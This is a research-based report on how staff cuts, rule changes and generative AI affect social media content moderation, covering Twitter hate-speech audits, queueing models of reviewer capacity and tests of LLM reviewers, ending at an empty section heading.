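Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, made the first systematic comparison of hate speech on Twitter before and after Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022. They took 49 hateful keywords from Reddit's hate communities and searched Twitter for them in five random five-minute windows on each day of 2022. They then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, to discard tweets that contained the words but probably weren't hateful. Hateful tweets rose sharply after the purchase, while tweets containing the ordinary word "thing" stayed fairly stable. They also followed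 195 users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November. The share of hateful words in these users' tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase, then fell, but remained higher than before.

A spike of a few weeks might have come from users celebrating or trying to provoke others. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) extended the count to 9 June 2023 in *X under Musk's leadership* and found that the increase had lasted.

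| Estimated weekly average | Before purchase | After purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Ordinary posts (baseline sample) | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on ordinary posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

Hickey and colleagues give the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in their introduction and 24% in their results, while the averages they print work out at 32%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, which is more than any of these figures, but the contrast between 70% and 4% is not reliable enough to quote. Most of the extra likes on hateful posts came from an increase in the number of such posts, since likes per hateful post rose by only 13%.

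The researchers checked 100 of the posts that passed their filter and judged 91 of them hateful, so the word list was reasonably accurate. However, it covers only open slurs in English, and Twitter's data feed returns only posts that are still online. The count therefore reflects both how many such posts users wrote and how many Twitter had already removed, and only the removals depend on moderators.

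Changes in fake account activity were less dramatic. Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same strings of hashtags, reposted the same things or were active at the same times. Posting by these coordinated accounts did not change significantly. Randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots after the purchase, but that comparison used only 100 accounts from each period, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers sampled by post, which gives busy accounts more weight. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies, which often come from spammers, had been declining but began to increase. None of these results support Musk's promise to defeat the spam bots, but the severe loss of safety staff also produced no measurable surge in coordinated activity, at least among the roughly 4,000 accounts that each method could identify out of 3.1 million.

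#### How much could lost staff explain?

In the 2023 paper, the researchers suggested that the loss of staff was a likely reason for the increase in bots, but said their methods could not prove it. The later study gives a strong reason for caution about blaming the cuts for the rise in hate speech, which began just before the purchase, when the old staff still worked there. Users may have expected Musk to tolerate more hate speech. The US midterm elections, held less than two weeks after the takeover, probably also contributed to the rise.

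Lost removals could also have added only a limited amount of hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% of the hateful tweets posted on one day in September 2022 were still online five months later. If Twitter was removing 20 of every 100 hateful tweets, stopping all removals would have raised the number online from 80 to 100, an increase of 25%. Hickey and colleagues measured an increase of about 50%. The comparison is rough because the two studies define hate differently, but it suggests that much of the rise came from users posting more hate.

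Weaker moderation might itself encourage abuse. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just above and just below the cut-offs at which software steps in. These comments are nearly alike, so differences in what the users who posted them did next are probably due to the moderation. Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less afterwards. If deletion deters people, a staffing cut could lead users to post more abuse, as well as leaving more of it up. X still relied on people to remove hate speech. Its 2024 transparency report attributes 99.75% of more than 2 million hate speech removals to human moderators, according to *HateBuffer* (2025).

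Response times reflect reviewers' work more directly. X told eSafety that its median time to respond to a report of hate rose from 10 hours before the takeover to 12 hours after it for tweets, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. X had no automated detection of hate in direct messages and relied on user reports alone, so a staff shortage would plausibly show up there first.

X also had more reports to deal with each day. It counted about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in Australia before the takeover and 830,000 after it, but the second period was two months shorter. If the first count began on 24 January 2022, the start of eSafety's reporting period, daily reports rose by about 23%. A similar rise worldwide could have lengthened the queue even if X had laid nobody off. X upheld 0.86% of the Australian reports before the takeover and 0.75% after it, a difference that eSafety did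 not consider significant.

A larger share of ads disappeared from Twitter after the layoffs, which few people would have predicted. For *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024) collected a 1% sample of all tweets from July to December 2022, identified 34,606 ads, and checked two weeks later which had disappeared. On an average day about 28% of ads disappeared, rising to about 44% from mid-November.

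A rise in the share of ads removed doesn't prove that Twitter policed ads better, because a wave of crude spam would raise that share even if Twitter's recall, the proportion of violating ads it caught, had fallen. Of the advertisers who had ads removed, 44% had opened their accounts after the study began, and three-quarters of those newcomers had run at least one sexual ad, which Twitter's policy forbids. Vekaria and colleagues estimate that Twitter removed about 63% of sexual ads. This is close to a measure of recall, but it covers the whole six months and can't show a change at the takeover. They also saw more ads with malicious links from December onwards. They suspected that Musk's amnesty for banned accounts was the cause, but noted that Twitter might just need more than two weeks to find such ads.

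The amnesty cannot have started the rise in hate, because Twitter announced it on 25 November, a month after the rise began, but it may have helped sustain it. According to press reports, Twitter reinstated 62,000 accounts, 75 of which had more than a million followers. X told eSafety that it had not given the reinstated accounts extra scrutiny. Of the 6,103 accounts that eSafety understood to be Australian, only 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct, so most of the people who returned had broken some other rule.

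Looser rules explain the rise in transphobic posts better than staff cuts do. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, from about 115 a week to 418, while homophobic posts rose by about a third and racist ones by 42%. In April 2023, X deleted its protections for transgender people from the hateful conduct policy. Under the new policy, reviewers would have left up posts they used to remove, regardless of how many reviewers X employed. Also that April, a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney set off the largest spike in the data.

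The evidence on paid verification is thin. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that Twitter failed to act on 99% of the hateful posts it flagged from subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid tier. There was no matching test of non-subscribers, or of any accounts before the takeover, so that figure can't show that subscription made a difference. X said that it applied the same rules to subscribers and did not amplify their posts.

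Some users also left for Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky. When people leave, bots make up a larger share of the remaining accounts even if nobody creates new bots, which could explain part of the rise in bot scores. The growth in ordinary posts suggests that there was no mass departure from Twitter, though its mix of users may have changed.

Finally, researchers could see much less of the platform after X ended free academic access to its data. Vekaria and colleagues had to stop collecting data altogether. Hickey and colleagues could collect only five minutes of ordinary posts a day in 2023, down from 25, and they reduced their 2022 sample to match. This makes the later figures noisier but doesn't obviously raise them.

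X's main defence is that the number of hateful posts is the wrong measure, because its policy is to limit how many people see them. It told eSafety that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts under its hateful conduct policy and that these received 81% less reach than a "healthy post". Musk had tweeted in December 2022 that views of hate speech were declining. Outsiders had no view counts from before the purchase, so Hickey and colleagues used likes, which track views moderately well (a correlation of 0.61). Likes per hateful post rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a general fall in reach. That rise and X's 81% figure could both be true if X labelled only a fraction of the hateful posts. But the 81% figure compares labelled posts with other posts. Comparing the reach of hateful posts before and after the takeover would settle the dispute, and X has the view counts to do that.

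### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

The researchers studying Twitter could at least apply one definition of hate throughout. A platform's own figures depend on its rules, so figures from before and after a rule change don't measure the same thing.

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, announced that the company would drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. Its software would scan only for serious violations, and Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting on lesser ones. Kaplan argued that Meta had been removing too many harmless posts.

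According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), US enforcement mistakes fell by more than 75%, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed steady. Fewer wrongful removals would benefit users, but a platform also makes fewer mistakes when it acts on fewer posts. If Meta had acted on a quarter as many posts with the same accuracy, its mistakes would have fallen by 75%.

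Steady or falling prevalence is just as hard to interpret when a platform changes its rules. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views are of posts that break the old rules, and this rises to 12 after the change. If the new rules permit 5 of those 12, the company reports a prevalence of 7. Its published figure has fallen by 30% while users see 20% more of the material that the old rules banned. To avoid this problem, an auditor can ask the platform to take a sample of views from before the change and another from after it, and label each under both sets of rules. Any difference between the two sets of labels for the same sample is due to the rules. The auditor can then compare the two samples under one set of rules to measure the combined effect of everything else that changed.

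Meta reported two exceptions to the otherwise steady figures, and neither had an obvious link to staffing. Views of violent and graphic content on Facebook increased. Meta attributed the increase to its own efforts to reduce mistakes and then took steps to correct it. Nudity on Instagram also appeared to rise, which Meta attributed to measurement, as it did with the similar rise later that year. An outsider who knew only about a recent layoff could have blamed the layoff for both changes.

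### A study that could isolate staffing

No published study appears to isolate the effect of staffing on a platform's ability to detect abuse. The lockdown comes closest to a test of that effect, but Facebook also changed its software and rules during it. The Twitter studies measure the combined effect of a change of ownership and everything that came with it.

Comparing languages on the same platform can help separate the effect of staff cuts from that of other changes. A new owner, a looser rule or a better video generator usually affects every language, whereas a company can lay off its reviewers in one language and keep them in another. Suppose a platform dismisses its Polish-speaking reviewers in January and its Portuguese-speaking reviewers in July. Researchers collect posts in both languages soon after publication, and native speakers label them against one fixed rule. A week later,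 the researchers measure recall for each language, which is the share of violating posts the platform has removed.

| Recall within a week | October–December | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish (reviewers leave in January) | 40% | 25% | 23% |
| Portuguese (reviewers leave in July) | 50% | 45% | 32% |

After the Polish reviewers are laid off in January, recall for Polish falls by 15 points. Portuguese recall falls by 5 points over the same months with its reviewers still in place, so something other than the layoff probably lowered recall in both languages by about 5 points. The estimated effect of losing the Polish reviewers is therefore 10 points, not the 15 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. In July, Portuguese recall falls by 13 points and Polish by 2, so the estimate for losing the Portuguese reviewers is 11. A single outside event could not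 easily produce two such similar gaps six months apart.

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences, and *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) applies it to a mass ban on Reddit. It assumes that the two languages would have moved in parallel without the cuts. Researchers can test this assumption on earlier quarters, but they can't prove it for the months being compared. A Polish election could cause a surge of abuse in Polish alone. The platform might also introduce new software in some languages first, as Facebook did in 2020, or choose to cut where detection was already getting worse. The July estimate will also understate the harm of the Portuguese cut if the Polish classifiers are still deteriorating for lack of fresh labels. Comparing Portuguese with a third language that keeps its reviewers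 throughout would solve this last problem.

The study would be expensive. To detect a 10-point effect reliably, researchers would need about 725 violating posts for each language in each period. If 0.3% of posts break the rule, as in the earlier example, they would have to label nearly a million randomly chosen posts for the January comparison alone. They could label considerably fewer if they oversampled suspicious posts and weighted the results.

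More posts can't make up for too few languages, because one local event can distort everything written in a language. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from social network X* (2024) mentions that X went from 11 EU languages to 7, which might have been enough languages for a comparison. If the four that lost all their moderators had also shown the four largest falls in recall, the probability of that match by chance would have been 1 in 330, because there are 330 ways to pick four languages out of 11.

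Such a test can still miss a real effect if few people were reviewing content before the cuts. *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (Dutch News, 2023) reports that X had 81 moderators who spoke German, 52 who spoke French, 41 who spoke Portuguese and one with professional proficiency in Dutch. If that one person left, recall for Dutch might hardly change, but that would not show that X could safely dismiss its 81 German speakers.

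Platforms' DSA reports already provide data on moderator staffing by language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses them to show that the number of moderators relative to the volume of posts varies widely between languages. There is little comparable data on enforcement. Platforms don't have to disclose the language of the posts they act on, and none of the eight large platforms that the research programme AlgoSoc examined did so. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* adds that X's report provides no meaningful link between the hate speech reports it receives and the posts it removes. Researchers would therefore have to collect and label the posts themselves, and they would have to start before a cut, which they may not know is coming.

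Comparing languages also can't measure the effect of losing engineers or investigators whose work covers the whole platform. Losing them would lower recall in both Polish and Portuguese, and the method would subtract that drop along with the effects of looser rules and better AI tools. At X, where engineers took the largest percentage cut, that drop could be the largest part of the damage.

A platform could measure the effect of losing reviewers more easily than any outsider because it can randomise. When it cuts human review, it could keep the old level of review for a random 2% of posts and compare recall between those posts and the rest. Both groups would face the same abusers, rules and software in the same week, so any difference in recall would come from the reduction in human review. A regulator could ask for this comparison before the layoffs begin, while the staff needed to run it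 are still employed.

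## Working out how many reviewers are needed

The Twitter studies show that the effect of a cut is hard to measure afterwards. An auditor can also estimate how many reviewers the workload requires and compare that with how many the platform still has. The basic calculation uses the number of items that arrive for review each hour, the number a reviewer can decide in an hour, and the number of reviewers at work.

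Suppose 100 reviewers each decide 30 items an hour, or 3,000 in total. If 2,700 items arrive every hour, the team keeps up. If the platform then cuts the team to 80, they can decide only 2,400 items an hour, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour. If reviewers take items in order of arrival, the wait for a decision gets three hours longer every day. To stop the backlog growing, the platform has to leave 300 of every 2,700 items (11%) unreviewed. If AI then doubles the volume to 5,400 items an hour, 56% go unreviewed.

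| Share of items unreviewed | 2,700 items an hour | 5,400 items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviewers | 0% | 44% |
| 80 reviewers | 11% | 56% |

Most of the 56% left unreviewed comes from the extra volume, since even the full team would have left 44% unreviewed. But the cut also has a larger effect at the higher volume. Losing 20 reviewers removes capacity for 600 reviews an hour. The platform needed only 300 of those reviews at the old volume, but it needed all 600 at the new one.

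The example assumes that any reviewer can decide any item, at a constant speed, around the clock. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook's planners built because they found such assumptions too simple. At Facebook a review could take a few seconds or many minutes, and two users who reported the same post created two jobs. Reviewers were productive for only part of their paid hours, and they could work only on the languages and subjects they had skills in. An auditor should therefore do the calculation separately for each language and type of abuse, because reviewers who work only in English can't review a fraud video in Bengali, even when they have time to spare.

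The queue can also grow more slowly than the amount of abuse. In the earlier classifier example, the software flagged 12,670 posts, of which only 2,700 broke a rule. If the number of violating posts doubled, it would flag 15,370, an increase of 21%, because most of the queue consists of innocent posts. The 80 reviewers would then leave 27% of the queue unreviewed, compared with 56% if the whole queue doubled. For AI to double the whole queue, it would also have to produce many more innocent posts that look like violations, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

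### Why a large queue looks healthy until it passes capacity

If items arrived evenly and each took exactly two minutes, 90 reviewers would be enough for 2,700 items an hour. Real arrivals come in bursts, so a team needs spare reviewers. A standard rule in queueing theory, which *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) discusses, makes the number of spare reviewers proportional to the square root of the workload. The square root of 90 is about 9.5, so a team of 100 is about right. For a workload that occupies 9,000 reviewers, the same rule gives only 95 spare reviewers, or about 1%. Random bursts matter less in a large pool, so it can keep its staff busy nearly all the time while items hardly wait at all, but a 2% cut would leave it with too few reviewers for the workload.

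Waiting times give little warning that a team is close to this point. The next table shows the average wait at the same 2,700 items an hour, calculated with the textbook formula for random arrivals and variable review times.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3 seconds |
| 95 | 95% | 12 seconds |
| 91 | 99% | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 89 | 100% | Grows without limit |

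A manager who removed nine reviewers one at a time would see waits of under two minutes and might reasonably conclude that the team had been too big. Removing two more would start a backlog that never clears. Makhijani and colleagues found a similar jump when they used Facebook's simulator to test a plan to give reviewers in Texas an extra queue. The reviewers' work grew by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653 out of an available 1,660, and the average time to a decision rose sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

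Triage can hide even this late warning, because items that nobody reviews are not counted in the average response time. An auditor should therefore ask what share of items leave the queue without a decision, and how far down the ranking reviewers get. According to Digital Policy Alert, the UK regulator Ofcom consulted in June 2025 on draft codes that call for performance targets, a prioritisation strategy and adequate resourcing of moderation at large or multi-risk services.

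A platform can fairly reply that nobody ever reviewed everything. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), two of whose four authors work at Meta, treats content moderation as permanently overloaded. The harm missed then depends on which items go unreviewed. If the ranking is good, the bottom 11% of the queue contains far less than 11% of the harm.

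Better ranking can also make up for some of the lost reviewers. Suppose that one text post and one video, equally likely to be violations, arrive each hour, and a reviewer can decide only one item an hour. The text post gets 2,000 views an hour for five hours. The video gets 3,000 views in its first hour. Half of all videos then stop getting views, and the other half get 6,000 an hour for four more hours. A new video has more current views and more expected views than a text post, so a ranking based on either always puts the video first, and the unreviewed text posts collect an average of 10,000 views for every hour the reviewer works. If the reviewer instead lets each video run for an hour, reviews only those that take off, and spends the remaining time on new text posts, the average across both kinds of post falls to 8,000.

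Gocmen and colleagues simulated a ranking rule based on this idea, using real YouTube viewing histories and invented violation probabilities. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews than existing rules to prevent the same number of violating views. At 20%, 80 reviewers would prevent as many violating views as 100 did before. A platform that improved its ranking while cutting staff could make a serious argument from this result, but the reduction wouldn't offset a doubling of volume, and the platform could make it only once.

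### What AI does to the work

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on day-long workshops with 43 experts from industry, civil society and academia. Each of the five groups specialised in one subject: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. All five said that AI was increasing the volume and speed of abuse. One child-safety expert described workloads growing, "sometimes a couple of hundred percent more a year", while resources stagnated.

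That figure is one person's impression from one field, so using it in a staffing model for election content, for example, would be a mistake. The election experts expected AI to make only a modest difference, because harmful material had overwhelmed moderation before AI arrived. The scam experts expected both sides to benefit and the uneasy balance between them to continue. Most of the research team worked at Google, which hosted the workshops. The last workshop took place in January 2025, so the participants were describing weaker AI models than those now in use.

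The child-safety group had particular reason to worry about variety. Defences against child abuse imagery developed around a stock of perhaps several hundred thousand images that kept recirculating. In 2023 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of such imagery, received a million reports in one day for the first time. A single viral meme was responsible, and the centre coped only because software could group the copies. If AI had generated a different image for each report, the software could have grouped far fewer of them.

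Other kinds of variety slow each decision. An extremism expert described AI-generated landscapes with fragments of terrorist propaganda worked into them, which followers recognise but moderation software misses. A scam expert pointed out that one prompt can now produce disinformation in ten languages. This sends work to the smallest language teams, which have the least spare capacity.

Many participants hoped that AI would take over the easy decisions and leave people more time for hard ones. A participant in the hate and harassment group feared that an executive would see cheap software removing the obvious abuse and expensive people puzzling over what might just be a poem. The arithmetic supports this concern. Suppose three-quarters of the 2,700 items an hour are easy and take one minute each, while the rest take five minutes, so the average is still two minutes. If AI decides all the easy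 items, it handles 75% of the queue but only 37.5% of the work. The hard items still require 56 of the original 90 reviewers. Meta's plan to give AI 90% of content review therefore doesn't imply that a tenth of the reviewers will be enough.

### Hiring against compound growth

If the volume of abuse keeps growing, hiring may only postpone the shortage. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proves that review capacity which grows by a fixed amount each year must eventually fall behind a workload that grows by a fixed percentage. If capacity starts at *s* times the workload and grows each year by a fraction *a* of its starting level, while the workload grows at rate *g*, the workload overtakes capacity after *t* years, where

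(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*).

The team of 100 starts with capacity 1.11 times its workload. If the workload grows by 30% a year and the platform hires nobody, the team falls behind in about five months. Hiring ten people a year extends that to nearly eight months. Doubling capacity at the start delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years. If the child-safety expert's figure is right and workloads can triple in a year, doubling capacity delays it by less than eight months.

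Slowing the growth helps more. With no hiring, halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time before the team falls behind. Naito therefore recommends limiting how much material enters review. A platform could similarly cap how many ads or posts a new, unverified account can publish, though abusers would respond by opening more accounts.

Naito did not fit the model to data, and was writing about patent offices, courts and academic peer review, where somebody has to examine every submission. Platforms do not have to review every post. Their users also have limited time to look at posts, so extra posts mostly compete for the same views, and reviewers can concentrate on what people see. These differences make Naito's result less alarming for public posts, but they offer little reassurance about scams in private messages, where a fraudster needs only one person to read each message.

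The proof also doesn't apply if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the workload. Meta could argue that AI reviewers make this possible, because a company can run more copies of a model much faster than it can train people. How far that is true depends partly on how accurate the AI is and how much human time its decisions still take up.

### How scarce reviewers come to check less

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of human time in any team that checks AI output, and content moderation is one possible use. In the model, the AI drafts a decision instantly, a person may spend time checking it, and some of the errors that slip through come back later as extra work. On a platform, this extra work would include appeals against wrongful removals.

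In this model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking and rework together take less human time than deciding the item by hand. In the paper's illustration, AI saves 15% of the time per item. With 80 reviewers and 2,700 items an hour, the platform would have to use AI on 74% of items to stop the backlog growing. At 5,400 items an hour, even using AI on every item would leave enough work for 153 people. For 80 people to keep up, AI would have to cut the human time per item from two minutes to about 53 seconds, including time spent on appeals and corrections.

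The model's other main result concerns how carefully people check. Every minute a reviewer spends on one decision delays everything else in the queue, and in a congested queue that delay is more costly. The best policy for the team as a whole is to check a decision only if its probability of being wrong is higher than

*θ* / (*κK*),

where *θ* is the cost of using up reviewer time, *κ* is how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the loss when an error gets through. As the queue becomes more congested, *θ* rises and so does the threshold.

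Bartolucci and Vivo give a numerical example in which risky drafts become more common. The chance of error below which reviewers pass a decision without checking it rises from 11% to 33%, so they no longer check a decision with a one-in-four chance of being wrong. They also spend less time on the decisions they do check. By the paper's formula, the checking time for a decision with an even chance of being wrong falls by 73%. This happens in the model even though no reviewer is lazy or badly trained. An AI-driven fraud campaign could easily create these conditions, since it would bring both more items and more doubtful ones.

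Bartolucci and Vivo did not test this on a real review team, but Naito cites related research on patent examiners. Examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

When a platform misses a scam, the victim loses the money, and the case may never create more work for the platform. A company that counted only its own costs would therefore set *K* low and check very little. Fines and liability for losses raise *K* and so lower the threshold, even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

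Reviewing fewer posts also gives the classifier fewer new labels. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a system in which congestion delays those labels as well. If a platform saves reviewer time by sending people only the highest-scoring posts, it learns least about the harmful posts that its classifier gives low scores.

### What more reviewers could have done on Twitter

All these models rely on invented workloads. Tonneau and colleagues used real posts. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period that began on 21 September 2022, five weeks before Elon Musk's takeover. From these they drew samples of original tweets in eight languages, plus extra samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 sampled tweets against Twitter's own hate speech rule. On average across the languages,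 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

Detection was already poor before the cuts. The removal rate of about 20% after five months probably overstates Twitter's efforts, because it includes hateful tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, removed just 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hate and 8.2% of those who didn't. It did much better on other abuse. With other differences held constant, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Calls for violence did not disappear more often than other hate, though there were too few of them to detect a small difference.

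The five months included the takeover and the layoffs, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the old team, which was in place for roughly the first month, when most removals would normally happen. In that time, the team did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat the level of detection before a cut as an adequate standard. X could have shown truthfully that it removed as much hate after the layoffs as before, while still missing most of it.

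#### Ranking tweets for people to review

Software alone could not have solved the problem. The researchers tested widely used classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed. None of the classifiers achieved high precision and high recall at the same threshold, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. GPT-5.1 judged each tweet in isolation, using a general definition of hate and no labelled examples, so a platform that supplied the whole conversation might get better results.

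The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets containing 2,900 hateful ones, people who read the 32,000 with the highest scores would find about 1,450 hateful tweets, or one in every 22. A platform couldn't delete all 32,000 automatically, but people could realistically review them.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated such a system. The software ranks tweets by their hate score and by how many likes, replies and shares they get in their first ten minutes, and moderators work down from the top. Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. Because three moderators review each tweet they reach, each additional moderator increases the number of tweets reviewed by about 267 a day. The researchers used engagement as a stand-in for exposure, and counted how much of the engagement with hateful tweets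 was with tweets the moderators reviewed.

With the staffing that X reported, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure in the six languages with published figures. English, French and German speakers would have had meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers almost none. The table shows the cost of preventing 80% of exposure under the study's cautious assumptions and under its most favourable ones.

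| Yearly cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Three reviewers per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | One reviewer per tweet, 200 tweets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue | 1.3% of revenue |
| English | 1.3% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| German | $21 million | $3.4 million |

Twitter's revenue in 2021 was $5.08 billion, so 7.9% is about $400 million. Covering all eight languages would require 21,665 moderator positions under the cautious assumptions and 3,611 under the favourable ones. Concentrated exposure keeps the cost down. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of total engagement. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, regardless of exposure, would cost about twice as much, at 16.6% of revenue.

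Extra reviewers could therefore achieve a great deal at a cost a large company could afford. The researchers compare these costs with the largest fines regulators can impose: 10% of global turnover in the UK, 6% in the EU, and €50 million under the German law then in force. The costs for English and German are well below these maximums. The cost for all eight languages is above the EU maximum and not reliably below the UK one, though it includes languages such as Arabic and Turkish that are mostly outside both regulators' jurisdiction. A maximum fine is much larger than the fine a company expects to pay, so the comparison shows that a company can afford moderation, but not that moderation saves it money.

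#### How far to trust the simulation

The 24.5% figure combines tweets from before the layoffs with staffing from after them. No earlier headcounts by language were available, so Tonneau and colleagues used X's October 2023 report under the DSA. They assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate, because that was hate's share of manual decisions in 2024. The team in September 2022 was probably larger, but it removed little hate, and the tweets with the most engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Twitter evidently wasn't using its moderators as the simulation does, and more moderators might have achieved little without a better ranking.

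Several assumptions make extra reviewers look more useful than they would be. The simulation gives moderators credit for engagement in a tweet's first ten minutes, although much of it would happen before anyone could review the tweet. It also assumes they recognise all the hate they see, but the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately. The costs leave out managers, training and offices. On the other hand, many platforms use one reviewer where the simulation uses three, which alone would cut the cost by two-thirds. A platform's private classifiers can also use an account's history, so they may rank tweets better than the public ones.

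The estimates for single languages are also rough. The random samples contained 706 hateful tweets across all eight languages, only 58 of them in English, and the 95% confidence interval for the English cost runs from 0.3% to 1.7% of revenue. In German, the estimated cost of reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets is lower than that of preventing 80% of exposure. This reverses the overall pattern and may just be noise. The German estimate of $21 million is small for a company of X's size, but it pays for about 470 positions at the study's German wage. Under the 31% assumption, only about 25 of X's 81 German-speaking moderators work on hate, so the increase in staff would be enormous.

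Short hateful texts are probably an easy case for this method. Tonneau and colleagues expect similar results for written hate on Facebook and YouTube, but accept that images and video may need a different approach. A video takes longer to judge than a tweet, and the cost of review rises in proportion. Early engagement reveals little about a scam that a fraudster runs through private messages, or about a fake nude that circulates in one school. Ranking single posts also wouldn't bring a network of fake accounts to the top.

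The tweets also predate the release of ChatGPT, and most of their writers had no reason to test their wording against a classifier. A fraudster with a text generator can produce variants until one gets a low score, which would push that scam down the ranking to where reviewers would not see it. To estimate how many reviewers a platform needs for fraud, an auditor would have to measure again how many recent scams the software ranks near the top.

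## Testing whether AI models can replace human reviewers

Tonneau and colleagues used software to rank posts and left the decisions to people. Meta is now moving towards letting AI make most of the decisions too, and TikTok says automation already accounts for nearly all of its removals. This could end the shortage of reviewers, but whether platforms still detect abuse as well as before depends on how much of it the models catch in each language and of each type.

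An AI reviewer can be useful even if it is less accurate than a person, because the alternative is often no review at all. In the earlier example, 80 reviewers could decide 2,400 of the 5,400 items that arrived each hour. If they took items in no particular order and caught 90% of the violations they saw, they would catch 40% of the violations in the queue. A model that decided every item and caught 70% of the violations would do much better. An auditor should therefore compare the AI with the reviewers' actual results across the whole queue, counting violations they never reached as missed.

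### How an LLM reviewer works

An LLM reviewer receives a written rule, a post and any context the platform supplies, such as the rest of the conversation. It returns a decision, often with a short reason and a confidence level. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where LLMs label samples of posts to measure how common policy violations are. The rule is about 3,000 tokens long (roughly 2,000 words), and the reason is at most 100 tokens.

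An older classifier learns only from labelled examples, so a platform that changes a rule has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. An LLM takes the written rule as input, so policy staff can change the rule by editing the text. But small changes in wording can also change decisions when nobody meant to change the rule. The reason an LLM gives for a decision can help a person check it, but a plausible reason doesn't prove that the model decided on that basis.

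In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to follow whichever rule it is given. For each type of abuse, they wrote rules ranging from very permissive to very strict and labelled the same posts under each. A post could therefore violate one rule but not another, so the model had to use the text of the rule rather than rely on what abuse generally looks like.

This only works if the rules are clear. The team asked one LLM to reword each rule, used another to label posts under both versions, and examined the posts whose labels differed. They revised the rule and repeated this until both versions produced nearly the same labels. An auditor could use this check by rewording a platform's rule and counting how many decisions change.

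The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

| Type of abuse | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 64% | 89% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 95% | 72% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 84% | 93% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 100% | 17% |

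Both models did worst on harassment. GPT-4o was right about every post it flagged as harassment, but it missed 83% of the cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether this is because of their data or because harassment is harder to detect. One plausible reason is that harassment often depends on who is writing to whom, which the text of a single post may not reveal.

CoPE needs little computing power. It has 9 billion parameters, about 1% of the number its developers attribute to the leading models of the time. It can run on a single consumer-grade graphics card, and on a data-centre chip it decides in under a fifth of a second. It answers only yes or no, without giving a reason.

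CoPE was tested only on English text, and the rules deliberately left out anything that depends on whether a claim is true or what the author intends. The tests therefore don't show that CoPE can handle the Bengali video of the fake cricketer, which is fraud only because the investment scheme doesn't exist.

The precision figures would also change on a real platform. If half of the posts in the hate speech test were hateful, CoPE wrongly flagged about 11.5% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on a feed where 0.3% of posts break the rule, only about 2% of the posts it flagged would be violations. In the review queue from the earlier classifier example, where 21% of posts were violations, precision would be 69%, provided the harmless posts were no harder to judge than those in the test. A platform that quotes an accuracy figure should say what share of the test posts were violations.

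### Comparisons with human reviewers

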